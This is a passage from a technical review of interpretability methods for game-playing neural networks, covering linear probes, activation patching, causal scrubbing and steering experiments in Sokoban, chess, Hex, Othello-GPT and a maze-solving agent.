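Probes on the agent's activations scored far higher than probes on the raw observation, with little difference between the three layers. Adding the neighbouring squares greatly improved the observation probes but hardly changed the activation probes, which suggests that the network stores information about a square at the matching position in its grid. The comparison somewhat favours the activation probes, because a 1×1 observation probe receives only one square, whereas the activations at that position already include information from other parts of the board, as they would in an untrained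 convolutional network.

When the decoded labels were drawn as arrows on the board, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow was missing or wrong. From tick to tick, several routes grew at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets. In some levels, a longer, workable route replaced an earlier short one that would have blocked a corridor. The researchers also removed a wall during some runs to open a shorter route. The decoded plan switched to it in three of their five examples and stayed the same in the other two.

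To measure how the decoded plan gradually improved, the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps in each of 1,000 runs, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' macro F1 rose over these ticks, meaning that the decoded plan predicted what the agent would eventually do more accurately.

The extra time also helped the agent solve levels. In one set of levels, a box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The agent needed no waiting steps to solve at least half of the levels with a corridor of length 2, but it needed two for length 10 and three for length 14. A search that works backward from the far end, a few squares at a time, would produce this pattern.

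Finally, the researchers saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training and trained new probes on each copy. The better the probes predicted the two concepts, the more extra levels the agent solved when it had time to wait. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because many abilities improve together early in training. The labels also change with the agent's behaviour. If an early agent moves erratically, no probe can predict its future well, so a low score may reflect that limit rather than a missing representation.

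### Writing a different plan into the network

All of this evidence is compatible with a network that records its future moves in one place and chooses them in another. Bush and colleagues therefore edited the decoded plan. To make a square carry label *k*, they added the probe's weights for that label to the activations at that position. This is certain to raise the probe's own score for the label, since

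$$w_k\cdot(g+w_k)=w_k\cdot g+|w_k|^2 .$$

A changed reading at an edited square is therefore no evidence about the agent. The informative result is what the agent does next.

They built levels with a short route and a long route, in which the agent normally takes the short one. The routes were for the agent itself in one type of level and for a box in the other. At every step, they added the vector for "never" along the short route. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, until the agent set off along it. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with vectors of similar length from randomly initialised probes. The table shows success rates averaged over five probes, with the standard deviation between probes in brackets.

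| Edited layer | Agent route, trained | Agent route, random | Box route, trained | Box route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% (0.5) | 33.7% (32.7) | 56.2% (1.4) | 31.5% (13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1% (1.9) | 29.8% (36.8) | 72.7% (1.1) | 30.9% (25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8% (0.0) | 27.8% (37.9) | 80.6% (2.4) | 4.1% (5.4) |

The trained probes worked consistently, but the random probes' success rates varied enormously. For agent routes at layer 3, the random probes averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, which is possible only if at least one of the five succeeded in more than two thirds of the levels. One possible reason is that almost any strong disturbance on the short route can put the agent off it, leaving only the long route. Without the "never" edits, success fell in both types of level, and much more for agent routes. The result for box routes at layer 3 is the most convincing,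 because random vectors almost never worked there.

The 200 levels of each type consisted of 25 designs, each in eight rotated or reflected versions. The standard deviations measure differences between probes and do not indicate how much the results would vary with new designs.

A further experiment used 200 levels that the agent did not solve when given no time to wait. Each had a corridor that the agent must not block. The edits, which added one or two direction vectors, enabled it to solve levels of this kind. At layer 2, marking the agent's path into the corridor worked very well, but marking the direction of the box did no better than random vectors. At layer 3, marking the box worked much better than marking the agent's path. The probes had scored about equally well at every layer, so no one could have predicted from their scores where an edit would work.

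These results are good evidence that the agent's moves depend on something in the directions the probes found. They don't establish that everything in those directions affects its moves. Later work on Sokoban found that such probes mix channels that affect the agent's moves with channels that are only correlated with them.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. McGrath and colleagues probed its network for human chess concepts but did not edit the network to test whether it uses them. Many of the concepts came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and the researchers wrote another 116. They trained a separate probe for each concept at each layer and at each of many stages of the network's training. They trained the probes to have mostly zero weights, to keep them from learning complicated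 relationships of their own.

Probes for numerical concepts were scored by r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average. One control applied a probe to the network's input, and another trained a probe to predict random numbers. A probe could read the number of pieces on the board from the input and from every layer throughout training, so being able to decode it reveals nothing about what the network learned.

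Probes could hardly predict Stockfish's overall score for a position at first, and their predictions began to improve substantially only after 16,000 training steps. From 64,000 steps, r² was above 0.75 for probes applied after ten of the network's 20 blocks. The positions came from a fixed collection of human games, so neither the positions nor the labels changed during training. The improvement must therefore have come from changes in the network. The Sokoban probes don't support as firm a conclusion about the early stages of training. The drawback is that the positions were not from AlphaZero's own games.

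For some concepts, such as threats, scores peaked in an early layer and then dropped. The network may have used the information and then discarded it, or later layers may have stored it in a form that a linear probe can't decode, and the scores are consistent with either explanation.

The probe's largest errors included 12 positions where its estimate of the Stockfish score was far too favourable to White. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can leave out a capture that is about to happen, because its search will work through the exchange. Accounting for the capture is more useful for AlphaZero's network. The probe therefore seems to have found a quantity in the network that is similar to the Stockfish score but not the same, even though the probe itself scored highly.

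McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure only correlation, and explain why causal tests are difficult in chess. Suppose a queen can't move without exposing its own king to check. Any edit to the board that stops the opponent from taking the queen also changes other facts, such as whether the king is in check. Editing the network's activations instead avoids this problem, but may put the network into a state that never arises in play.

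They find that probes can tell whether the opponent threatens checkmate, and take this as a sign that the network looks at least one move ahead. Without an intervention, this result shows that the network makes information about the threat available, but not that this information affects its choice of move.

### Probes and behavioural tests in Hex

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) compared probes with tests of play in an AlphaZero-type agent that plays Hex. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Hex players know many useful patterns, such as the *bridge*, in which two of a player's pieces have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player can fill the other and still connect the pieces.

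For each of nine such concepts, the researchers built 2,500 boards with and without the pattern and trained linear probes to tell them apart. As a control, they scrambled the cells of every board in the same way, which kept the information on the board but destroyed the patterns that matter in Hex. They measured how much better the probes did on the original boards than on the scrambled ones.

The behavioural tests used 100 boards per concept. For useful patterns such as the bridge, the opponent attacked the pattern and the agent had to reply correctly or lose. For *dead cells*, which can't affect the result no matter who fills them, the agent had to avoid wasting a move on one. The test for *captured cells*, which a player can make dead, was similar.

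By the end of training, the agent used all of the useful patterns to win, and probes could detect them. It still played pointless moves in about 25% of the tests with dead or captured cells, and probes were also worse at detecting these concepts. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the agent has little reason to avoid a wasted move that doesn't change who wins.

The two measures agreed at the end of training, but play had started to improve before the probes' accuracy did. The agent combines its network with a tree search, which can find a winning reply by trying it out. The researchers think the search found the patterns first and the network learned them later, when it was trained to imitate the search. If so, the early successes didn't depend on the representations that the probes later found.

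An agent could also pass the behavioural tests without using each concept separately. Lovering and colleagues note that an agent could arguably pass all the tests for useful patterns by interrupting a chain the opponent is about to complete. They did not check whether an error in representing a pattern leads to an error in using it. A good probe score and good play on the same concept could therefore have different causes.

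### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs turns them over, so a disc can change colour many times. Othello-GPT is a small transformer that receives only a list of moves and predicts a legal next move. Its training included neither the rules nor a picture of the board. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the original researchers recovered the board from its activations with nonlinear probes, which left open whether the probes, rather than the network, had computed the board.

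Later researchers found that linear probes were enough if the labels were "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white". Simple algebra suggests why the choice matters. Let *m* be +1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let *t* be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The colour of the disc, with +1 for black, is

$$c = m\,t .$$

If the network stores *m* and *t* separately, a linear probe can read either but can't calculate their product. A poor score for "black" and "white" would then be due to the choice of labels, not to missing information about the board.

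Garg tested both kinds of label on 1,000 random games. The floor was the accuracy of predictors that received information such as who had placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but never turned any discs over. They were right about 80% of the time, whereas guessing would give 46%. A linear probe for black, white and empty squares reached 74%, which is better than guessing but worse than these predictors, which ignore the game's central rule. A linear probe for "mine", "theirs" and "empty" reached 98.6%, recovering 92% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score. This is strong evidence that the network tracks which discs have been turned over.

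Researchers also edited the board represented in the network's activations, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes that editing a single layer had some effect but editing several worked better. Reading the board at one layer may therefore be easier than controlling it there. *MetaOthello* (2026) made similar edits to transformers trained on several versions of Othello. A probe for ordinary Othello could edit the board in another version about as accurately as that version's own probe, even though the two probes' directions were only moderately similar. The similarity of two directions therefore does not reliably predict whether they have the same effect.

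Sparse autoencoders gave a less clear picture of the board. They learn features without labels, so they aren't trained to represent individual squares. A 2024 report found that they captured only 9 of 180 board-state features in Othello-GPT. Few single features matched the state of a single square, though combinations of features might do better. The low count doesn't show that the board is missing, since linear probes can read it and edits to it change the predicted moves. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) still prefers sparse autoencoders, arguing that linear probes mainly detect whatever is useful for classification.

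A network can handle the game inconsistently even when the board can be decoded from it. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, describe a study by Vafa and colleagues of a version trained on championship games. When two openings led to the same board, this network could predict a move after one but not after the other. It also produced mostly invalid games when researchers replaced a small share of its moves with other legal ones. The version trained on random games did not have this problem. Cao and colleagues conclude that a network can rely on memorised sequences even when its board can be decoded almost perfectly. Their own linear probes distinguished legal moves from three kinds of illegal move in the version trained on random games, but they left the question of cause to future work.

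### When the probe's direction is not the one the agent reads

The blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* applies the approach of Bush and colleagues to two agents that must use different corridors. Each agent knows its own goal but has to infer its partner's. A linear probe on one agent's activations did no better than chance at predicting the partner's corridor at the start, but reached a macro F1 of 0.903 by the fifth step. Adding the probe's weights to the activations slightly shifted the probabilities of the agent's next move, but the shift was larger than with a random vector for only one of the three corridors. The agent's longer-term behaviour didn't change.

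The probe's high score may partly reflect what was visible, since the partner's position could reveal its goal by the fifth step. The post reports no probe on the raw observation. The author offers another explanation for the failed edit, which is that the policy uses a different direction from the one that best predicts the goal.

This can happen even if the agent does use the information. Suppose that activation *a* contains a noisy version of the partner's goal and activation *b* an exact copy, and that the policy reads only *a*. A probe trained to predict the goal would rely on *b*. If the policy reads the activations through weights *r*, then adding α times the probe's weights *w* changes what it reads by

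$$\alpha\, r\cdot w .$$

With *r* = (1, 0) and *w* = (0, 1), this is zero for any α. Deleting *b* would have no effect either. *Refit the Probe* (2026) states in its title that ablating a single direction does not test whether something is necessary. A failed edit is therefore evidence that the agent doesn't use the direction the probe found, but it doesn't prove that the agent ignores the information.

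A researcher who only wants to forecast where a Sokoban agent will push a box can use a probe that performs well on new runs, whether or not the agent uses the same activations. The forecast is reliable only while new levels resemble those on which the researcher tested the probe, because a correlation between the activations and the moves can disappear when the levels change. To claim that the agent pushes the box there *because of* the decoded plan, the researcher needs to show that an edit to the activations changes the push as predicted and that a control edit of the same size doesn't.

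## Changing an activation and predicting what the agent will do

A causal claim about an agent compares two sets of move probabilities for the same observation. One is the ordinary policy π(*a* | *o*). To get the other, a researcher runs the network on *o*, overwrites the activations of some component *C* with new values *z*, and lets the later layers finish the computation. The effect on move *a* is

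$$\Delta(a)=\pi(a\mid o,\;C\leftarrow z)-\pi(a\mid o).$$

A nonzero effect is weak evidence by itself, as with the edits to the Sokoban agent's plan. The agent's move has to change in the way the claim predicts, and a control edit of the same size should not have the same effect.

Predicting the result of an experiment is a demanding standard. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applied it to language models by having AI agents predict the effects of editing prompts. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

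### Removing, resampling and steering

Researchers who remove a component usually want to know whether it carries information that matters for the task. Zero ablation instead tests whether the network does equally well with a zero in the component's place. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 article by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argued that this slight difference can make both zero ablation and mean ablation misleading.

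Suppose an activation *a* is +1 in half of all frames and −1 in the other half, regardless of where the cheese is, and the next layer uses only *a*². Since *a*² is always 1, it gives the later layers no information about the cheese. Setting *a* to zero or to its average, which is also zero, changes *a*² to 0 and may change the move. Copying *a* from another randomly chosen frame leaves *a*² at 1 and correctly shows no effect. Redwood Research recommends this kind of resampling because it keeps the activation's usual range of values and removes only their connection to the current input.

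Resampled values occur on real observations, but they may never occur together with the rest of the network's current activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. If a pair of activations always lies within a circle of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) can both occur. Copying the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. The paper also proves that enough patches of this kind will leave any region except a box with sides parallel to the axes. In the maze agent, copying one cheese channel from a maze where the cheese is elsewhere makes that channel disagree with every other channel that tracks the cheese, which never happens in play.

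In steering, a researcher sets a component's value to test whether the component can produce a behaviour. Removing the buzzsaw feature from the CoinRun agent showed that the agent relies on it to avoid many buzzsaws. A steering experiment would instead write the feature into an empty frame, which might make the agent jump when there is nothing to avoid. The chosen values need not resemble any that occur in play, and Grant and colleagues cite experiments on language models that multiplied a feature's activation by up to 15.

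Geiger (2025) describes activation patching, causal scrubbing and steering within a single causal theory. In practice, the methods differ in which values researchers insert and which claims they can test by inserting them.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests whether behaviour stays the same, whereas most patching experiments look for a change. A researcher states a hypothesis about the network, lists all the swaps of activations that should make no difference if the hypothesis is true, and makes them all at once.

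Redwood Research illustrates this with a network whose input contains three numbers. According to the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, and part D combines the two checks. The third number and part C are irrelevant. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so the hypothesis implies that A's activation on one of these inputs can replace its activation on the other. C's activation can come from any input.

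The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. Whenever it needs an activation, it picks a random input for which the hypothesis predicts an equivalent value, and then does the same for whatever feeds into that activation. The network therefore runs on a patchwork of many inputs. The usual score compares three average losses:

$$\text{performance recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{shuffled}}-L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}}-L_{\text{original}}},$$

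where *L* with the subscript "shuffled" is the loss after randomly permuting the correct answers. A score of 100% means that the scrubbed network has the same average loss as the original.

One test used a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. A hypothesis about which attention heads matter and how two of them work recovered 88% of performance. Replacing the details about those two heads with details about the third gave 84%, and including both sets of details gave 72%. More specific hypotheses permit more swaps, so they have more chances to fail.

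The researchers also tested a common account of *induction* in language models, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. The simple version recovered only 35%, but the figure rose to 86% when they allowed information to flow along several more paths. This showed that the simple version was missing a large part of the mechanism.

A high score can still be misleading. If two features always occur together in the dataset, they permit the same swaps, so scrubbing can't distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. Mazes with the cheese always in the same corner would have this problem. Redwood Research also warns that a hypothesis may score too well if it leaves out parts of the network that suppress a mechanism, because removing them can improve performance on the inputs tested. One of the researchers later admitted they were confused about how to interpret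 the percentages. According to another comment on the article, the team gave up interpretability a few months after this work, and faithful explanations of anything beyond toy networks are infeasible.

### Eleven channels in a maze agent

In 2023, Mini and colleagues applied resampling and steering to one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained to study goal misgeneralisation. Its network has 15 convolutional layers and about 3.5 million weights. During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 block of squares in the top right corner.

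Mini and colleagues began with the agent's behaviour. In most mazes there is a *decision square*, where the route to the cheese separates from the route to the top right corner. In about 5,000 such mazes, with the cheese outside the region used in training, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model used three distances to predict, with 82.4% accuracy, whether the agent would reach it. One was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, which helped to predict the choice even after taking the number of steps into account. Straight-line distance would not affect an agent that planned the shortest route, so they concluded that the agent is drawn to the cheese more strongly when it is visually close.

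They then examined a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels of 16×16 activations. They compared the activations for the same maze with the cheese in different places and picked out by eye 11 channels whose positive activations followed the cheese. They reported no count of false alarms or misses, so the claim that these channels respond to the cheese's location rests on visual examples. Someone choosing channels by eye could also overlook one that marks the cheese faintly or as part of a more complicated pattern.

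The causal test follows the logic of scrubbing by replacing these channels' activations with ones from a different maze. If the channels affect the agent only through the position of the cheese, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the agent act as though its own cheese had moved. Over 200 mazes, resampling changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was elsewhere and in 11% when it was in the same place.

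The gap is far too large to be due to chance in 200 mazes, and it shows that the position recorded in these channels affects the agent's choice. The 11% shows that the channels also affect the choice in some other way. They may carry information about the walls, which differ between the two mazes, or mixing activations from two mazes may itself disturb the later layers.

The 60% of cases in which the move stayed the same are harder to interpret. The cheese in the second maze may lie down the same branch, in which case the agent should not change its move. The agent also often ignores real cheese, especially when it is far from the top right corner. A more informative score would use only mazes where the new position calls for a different move, and count how often the agent makes that move. The published score counts any change, including a turn in the wrong direction.

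In an appendix, Mini and colleagues report a stricter comparison with a control. They measured how much resampling changed the agent's move probabilities in 30 mazes, averaged over every open square.

| Channels resampled | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 randomly chosen others | 0.60% | 0.54% |

For the random channels, the position of the cheese in the second maze made little difference, so the extra effect of a different position is specific to the channels the researchers picked. But 0.88 is 70% of 1.26, so most of the effect of resampling the cheese channels remained when the cheese was in the same place. The percentages are small partly because most squares are in corridors, where the agent has little to decide. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the results are weaker than their hypothesis would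 predict if entirely accurate. They suggest they may have selected channels with an unusually large influence on the agent's moves, which would raise both numbers in the top row.

### Sending the mouse to another square

Mini and colleagues next tried to redirect the mouse by changing a single activation out of the layer's 32,768. They chose a square in the maze, found the matching position in channel 55, one of the 11, and set the activation there to +5.5. In many examples the mouse went towards the chosen square and ignored the real cheese, but in others it ignored the edit, as it sometimes ignores cheese.

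To measure this over whole mazes, they removed the cheese and targeted each open square in turn. Their score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the direct path of *n* steps:

$$P_{\text{path}}=\Big(\prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\pi(a_i\mid o_i)\Big)^{1/n}.$$

In 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 with the edit to channel 55. Setting one activation in each of the 11 channels to +1.0 raised it to 0.695.

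These figures are geometric means of the probabilities of each correct move, not the share of attempts in which the mouse arrives. For a ten-step path with a score of 0.647, the probability of making all ten correct moves is 0.647¹⁰, or about 1.3%. At 0.695 it is about 2.6%, so the gain from using all 11 channels is larger than it looks, although both edits leave the mouse far from fully controlled. The mouse may also arrive after a pause or a detour, which the score doesn't count. The researchers had tuned the strength of each edit to work well, choosing +5.5 by hand in a single maze.

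The agent was easiest to redirect to squares near its usual route from the bottom left to the top right corner. A single success may therefore reflect only a small effect, because the agent may already have been likely to go to that square. Mini and colleagues therefore also compared the edited agent with the unedited one, and found that the edit raised the score at every distance from that route.

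Real cheese on the target square drew the mouse there more reliably than any of the edits did, so the 11-channel account is incomplete. Mini and colleagues take the gap as a sign that other circuits also track the cheese, which is likely, since they found the channels by eye. Part of the gap may also arise because a single large number only crudely imitates the pattern that real cheese produces in a channel. Copying all 11 channels from a run with real cheese on the target square would help separate these explanations. If the mouse still went there less reliably than it goes to real cheese, the missing information would have to be in the other 117 channels.

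A further experiment used a *cheese vector*, which is the layer's activations with cheese in the maze minus its activations in the same maze without cheese. In 100 mazes, subtracting this vector greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square. Some of this success was inevitable. The researchers computed the vector with the mouse at its starting square, and there the subtraction gives

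$$A_{\text{cheese}}-(A_{\text{cheese}}-A_{\text{none}})=A_{\text{none}},$$

where *A* stands for the activations of all 128 channels. The later layers receive exactly what they would receive in a maze without cheese, so the agent must behave accordingly. The experiment becomes a real test when the mouse has moved, or when researchers use the vector from one maze in another. In their examples, such a transfer worked only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position.

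Adding the vector did not make the agent more likely to seek the cheese. It produces 2*A*(cheese) − *A*(none), which is not the activation pattern of any ordinary maze. If the vector controlled how strongly the agent is attracted to cheese, adding it should have had the opposite effect to subtracting it. Subtraction is better described as hiding the cheese at one location, although Mini and colleagues show a maze in which even this description fails. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner drew the agent there, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away.

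### How a patch can succeed for the wrong reason

Copying whole channels from a real maze limits what an edit can do. Researchers often want to patch something smaller, such as one direction across many channels, because a feature may not correspond to a single channel. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a patch can have the predicted effect even when the network never uses that direction to produce it.

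Suppose a component of the maze agent has two activations. The first, which Makelov and colleagues call *causally disconnected*, is 1 when the cheese is on the right and −1 when it is on the left, but no later layer uses it. The second, which they call *dormant*, would turn the mouse left if it were negative, but it is 0 in every real frame. Information about the cheese affects the agent's moves by some other path.

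To patch along a direction *v* of length one, a researcher changes only the amount of *v* in the activations. If *h* is the activation on the current frame and *h′* the activation on the frame that supplies the new value, the result is

$$h_{\text{patched}}=h+\big(v\cdot h'-v\cdot h\big)\,v .$$

Let *h* = (1, 0), *h′* = (−1, 0) and *v* = (1, 1)/√2. The amount of *v* is 1/√2 in *h* and −1/√2 in *h′*, so the formula adds −√2*v* = (−1, −1) to *h*, which gives (0, −1). The table compares this patch with others between the same two frames.

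| What the researcher patches | Activations afterwards | Number that later layers read |
|---|---|---|
| First activation | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Second activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Both activations | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Direction (1, 1) | (0, −1) | −1 |

Only the diagonal patch makes the mouse turn left. It takes the variation in one number, which the rest of the network doesn't use, and uses it to change a second number, which is otherwise constant. The patch therefore only appears to have found where the agent stores the direction of the cheese. Replacing the entire component with its real value from the other frame has no effect.

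Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. In their prompts, Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, and the model correctly continues with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in two layers pass on the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use it to select the other name. An *MLP layer*, which processes each position in the text separately, lies between these two groups of heads but seems to play no part in selecting the name.

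The researchers used *distributed alignment search*, which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it has the desired effect, which here was to make the model choose the wrong name. They searched in the MLP layer and in the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They then removed the part of each direction that their analysis identified as disconnected. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name (over 100% means the preference reversed on average) and how often it reversed the order of the two names' scores.

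| What the researchers patched | Reduction in preference | Reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the MLP layer, patching the direction had a much larger effect than patching the whole layer, but removing the disconnected part eliminated most of that effect. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. Further experiments showed that the heads known to carry the position write to the residual-stream direction. When the researchers repeated the search using an MLP layer with random weights, they found a direction with a stronger effect than the trained layer's. The successful patch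 is therefore little evidence of what the trained layer had learned.

They argue that the problem is probably common. An MLP layer in a typical transformer has four times as many activations as the residual stream. It can therefore receive a copy of information that the stream carries past it, and some combination of its activations could write almost anything back. An IMPALA network also carries activations past its layers, so a search for directions inside one of those layers could have the same problem. Mini and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing whole channels based on what they responded to, rather than searching for a direction with the desired effect. The risk is greater for the +5.5 edit, because they chose its strength based on the result.

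### Whether to call it an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend the search method, which several of them developed. Atticus Geiger is also an author of the paper they are replying to. They reject the word "illusion" and describe such directions as discoveries about how a network spreads information over many activations. They argue that real activations vary along directions that the next layer ignores, and that there is no reason to expect a genuine feature to avoid all of them.

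Their main example is a tiny network that turns a number *x* into three activations (*x*, 0, *x*) and outputs twice the second plus the third. The output is always *x*, and from the weights, the third activation appears to carry the information. But patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from *x* = 5 into *x* = 1 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced *x*.

Wu and colleagues then test the obviously genuine direction (0, 0, 1). Its disconnected part is (0, −0.4, 0.8), and the remainder is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, which loses 80% of the effect. The genuine direction therefore also looks like an illusion under the test used to identify the MLP direction in GPT-2 as one.

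This calculation depends on whether the remainder is rescaled. The patching formula requires a direction of length one, but the remainder has a length of about 0.45. If it is scaled up to length one, the patch gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the genuine direction keeps its full effect. (According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would increase the loss, but the arithmetic gives the opposite result.) The remainder of the suspicious direction (1, 1, 0) points the same way, so that direction also passes. Removing the disconnected part therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling.

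The example also shows that the result of patching a whole component depends on where the researcher draws its boundary. Patching the first two activations together leaves the output at 1, which reveals the problem with the diagonal direction, but patching all three gives 5, which hides it. In GPT-2 there were independent reasons to treat the MLP layer as a separate component, but an arbitrary group of channels in a maze agent may not have a natural boundary.

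Wu and colleagues also consider the effect small. They regard a reversal rate of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, and compare it with about 85% agreement with the predicted behaviour in their own work on another model. A large percentage reduction in the model's preference can leave its choice unchanged. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, and the other name has the remaining probability, the preference for the correct name falls by about 50% but that name is still more likely. Makelov and colleagues reply to this kind of objection in their appendix by pointing out that the known circuit uses several attention heads to write the position and several others to read it, so a patch to one component may contribute a lot without reversing the choice alone.

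In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues searched for directions that made a larger GPT-2 model give the location of one landmark when asked about another. They again found directions with strong effects in layers where patching the whole MLP activation had almost no effect. They fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues object that a direction fitted this way only has to produce the one answer used to fit it. This is a good objection, and Makelov and colleagues say the effect is strongest when a search overfits a small dataset. It doesn't refute the result about names, because Makelov and colleagues tested those directions on sentence templates, names, objects and places that they had not used in the search.

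The two groups disagree more about what counts as an explanation than about the experiments. A person who wants to steer the model can use a dormant pathway. But if the second activation in the two-number example is zero in every frame, it can't be why the mouse turned left in any of them. The patch produces the predicted move, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that the activation explains the agent's ordinary behaviour.

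### Controls for activation edits

The dispute suggests several controls for a direction that seems to redirect the mouse. Researchers can patch the whole component from the same source maze to see whether the effect is similar. If it is much weaker, they need to explain why, though the difference doesn't prove that the direction is spurious, since two genuine parts of a component may cancel each other. They should find the direction and choose the edit's strength in one set of mazes, then test the edit in another. Repeating the search with random weights in the component serves the same purpose as probing an untrained network.

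Another control is to check what the edit does inside the network. Grant and colleagues built a small circuit that sorts inputs into two classes, A and B, according to whether the total output of three units is positive. When they added the difference between the average activations of A and B to two inputs from class B, the circuit classified both as A, as the hypothesis predicted. But for one of these inputs, only the third unit was active, and that unit is inactive on every natural input. They call this a *hidden pathway*. Researchers could look for hidden pathways in an agent by recording which units in later layers become active after an edit but are never active on real frames.

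They can also measure how far the edited activations are from natural ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for networks that score the answers of language models, does this automatically. It collects ordinary activations, computes their mean μ and covariance Σ, and gives each patched activation *a* the distance

$$D=\sqrt{(a-\mu)^{T}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)} .$$

By default, it flags activations with *D* greater than 2. It treats a flagged activation as harmful if the patch changes the output by at least a tenth of the original difference between the two inputs. The threshold of 2 makes sense for a single number, but distances grow with the number of activations. If the 256 activations in one channel of the maze agent followed a normal distribution, an ordinary frame would have a *D* of about 16, and the default would flag nearly every frame. Comparing edited activations with those from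 a separate set of real frames would give a better threshold. Even then, a large distance and a large effect wouldn't show that the effect came from a hidden pathway.

Moving an activation outside its natural range is not always a problem. Grant and colleagues point out that a change in a direction the later layers ignore can't affect the output, and that some experiments make such a change on purpose to check that it has no effect. An unnatural value also doesn't undermine the claim that setting channel 55 to +5.5 often attracts the mouse, because the claim is about that value. But the claim that the mouse normally uses channel 55 to find cheese needs evidence from values the channel takes in play.

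An edit that has no visible effect in the mazes tested can also change how the network behaves elsewhere. Grant and colleagues extended their circuit with a number representing the context. With the same edit, the circuit gave the expected answer when this number was below 0.75 and a third, unrelated answer when it was between 0.75 and 1. Without the edit, a context in that range would not have produced the third answer. They recommend testing edits in varied contexts, but note that nobody can test every context.

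## Tracing a planning mechanism from weights to moves in Sokoban

Mini and colleagues redirected a mouse by editing a few channels, but did not work out how the network's weights put the position of the cheese into those channels. In *Interpreting learned search* (later revised as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the whole mechanism, from weights to moves, in an agent that plays Sokoban. They labelled its channels, edited them, interpreted the weights that connect them, and then changed some of those weights to see how the agent would play. No other published account of a game-playing agent connects weights to behaviour as fully, but the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

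### The network and its detours

The architecture comes from *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), which argued from behaviour alone that such networks plan: they learn from comparatively little data, cope with new levels, and solve more of them when they get extra time before the first move. The version Taufeeque and colleagues studied has 1.29 million weights. It learned from two billion steps of play on levels with four boxes, with a reward of 10 for finishing a level, 1 for each box placed on a target, and −0.1 for every step.

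An encoder of two convolutional layers processes the picture, in which each square of the board is one pixel. The recurrent part has the same layout as in the agent of Bush and colleagues, with three layers of 32 channels (96 in total) and three ticks before each move. A small fully connected network then computes the move probabilities. In each recurrent layer, convolutions compute four grids of numbers called gates, *f*, *i*, *j* and *o*, for every channel. These determine the memory *c* and the activations *h*:

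$$c=f\,c_{\text{previous}}+i\,j,\qquad h=o\,\tanh(c).$$

The multiplications are separate for each square. To simplify the analysis, the researchers mostly ignored *f* and the memory. Replacing *f* with its average at the first tick of every step lowered the solve rate by only 2.7%, but doing the same to *c* lowered it by 21.3%. The simplified account therefore leaves out something the agent uses in a fair number of levels.

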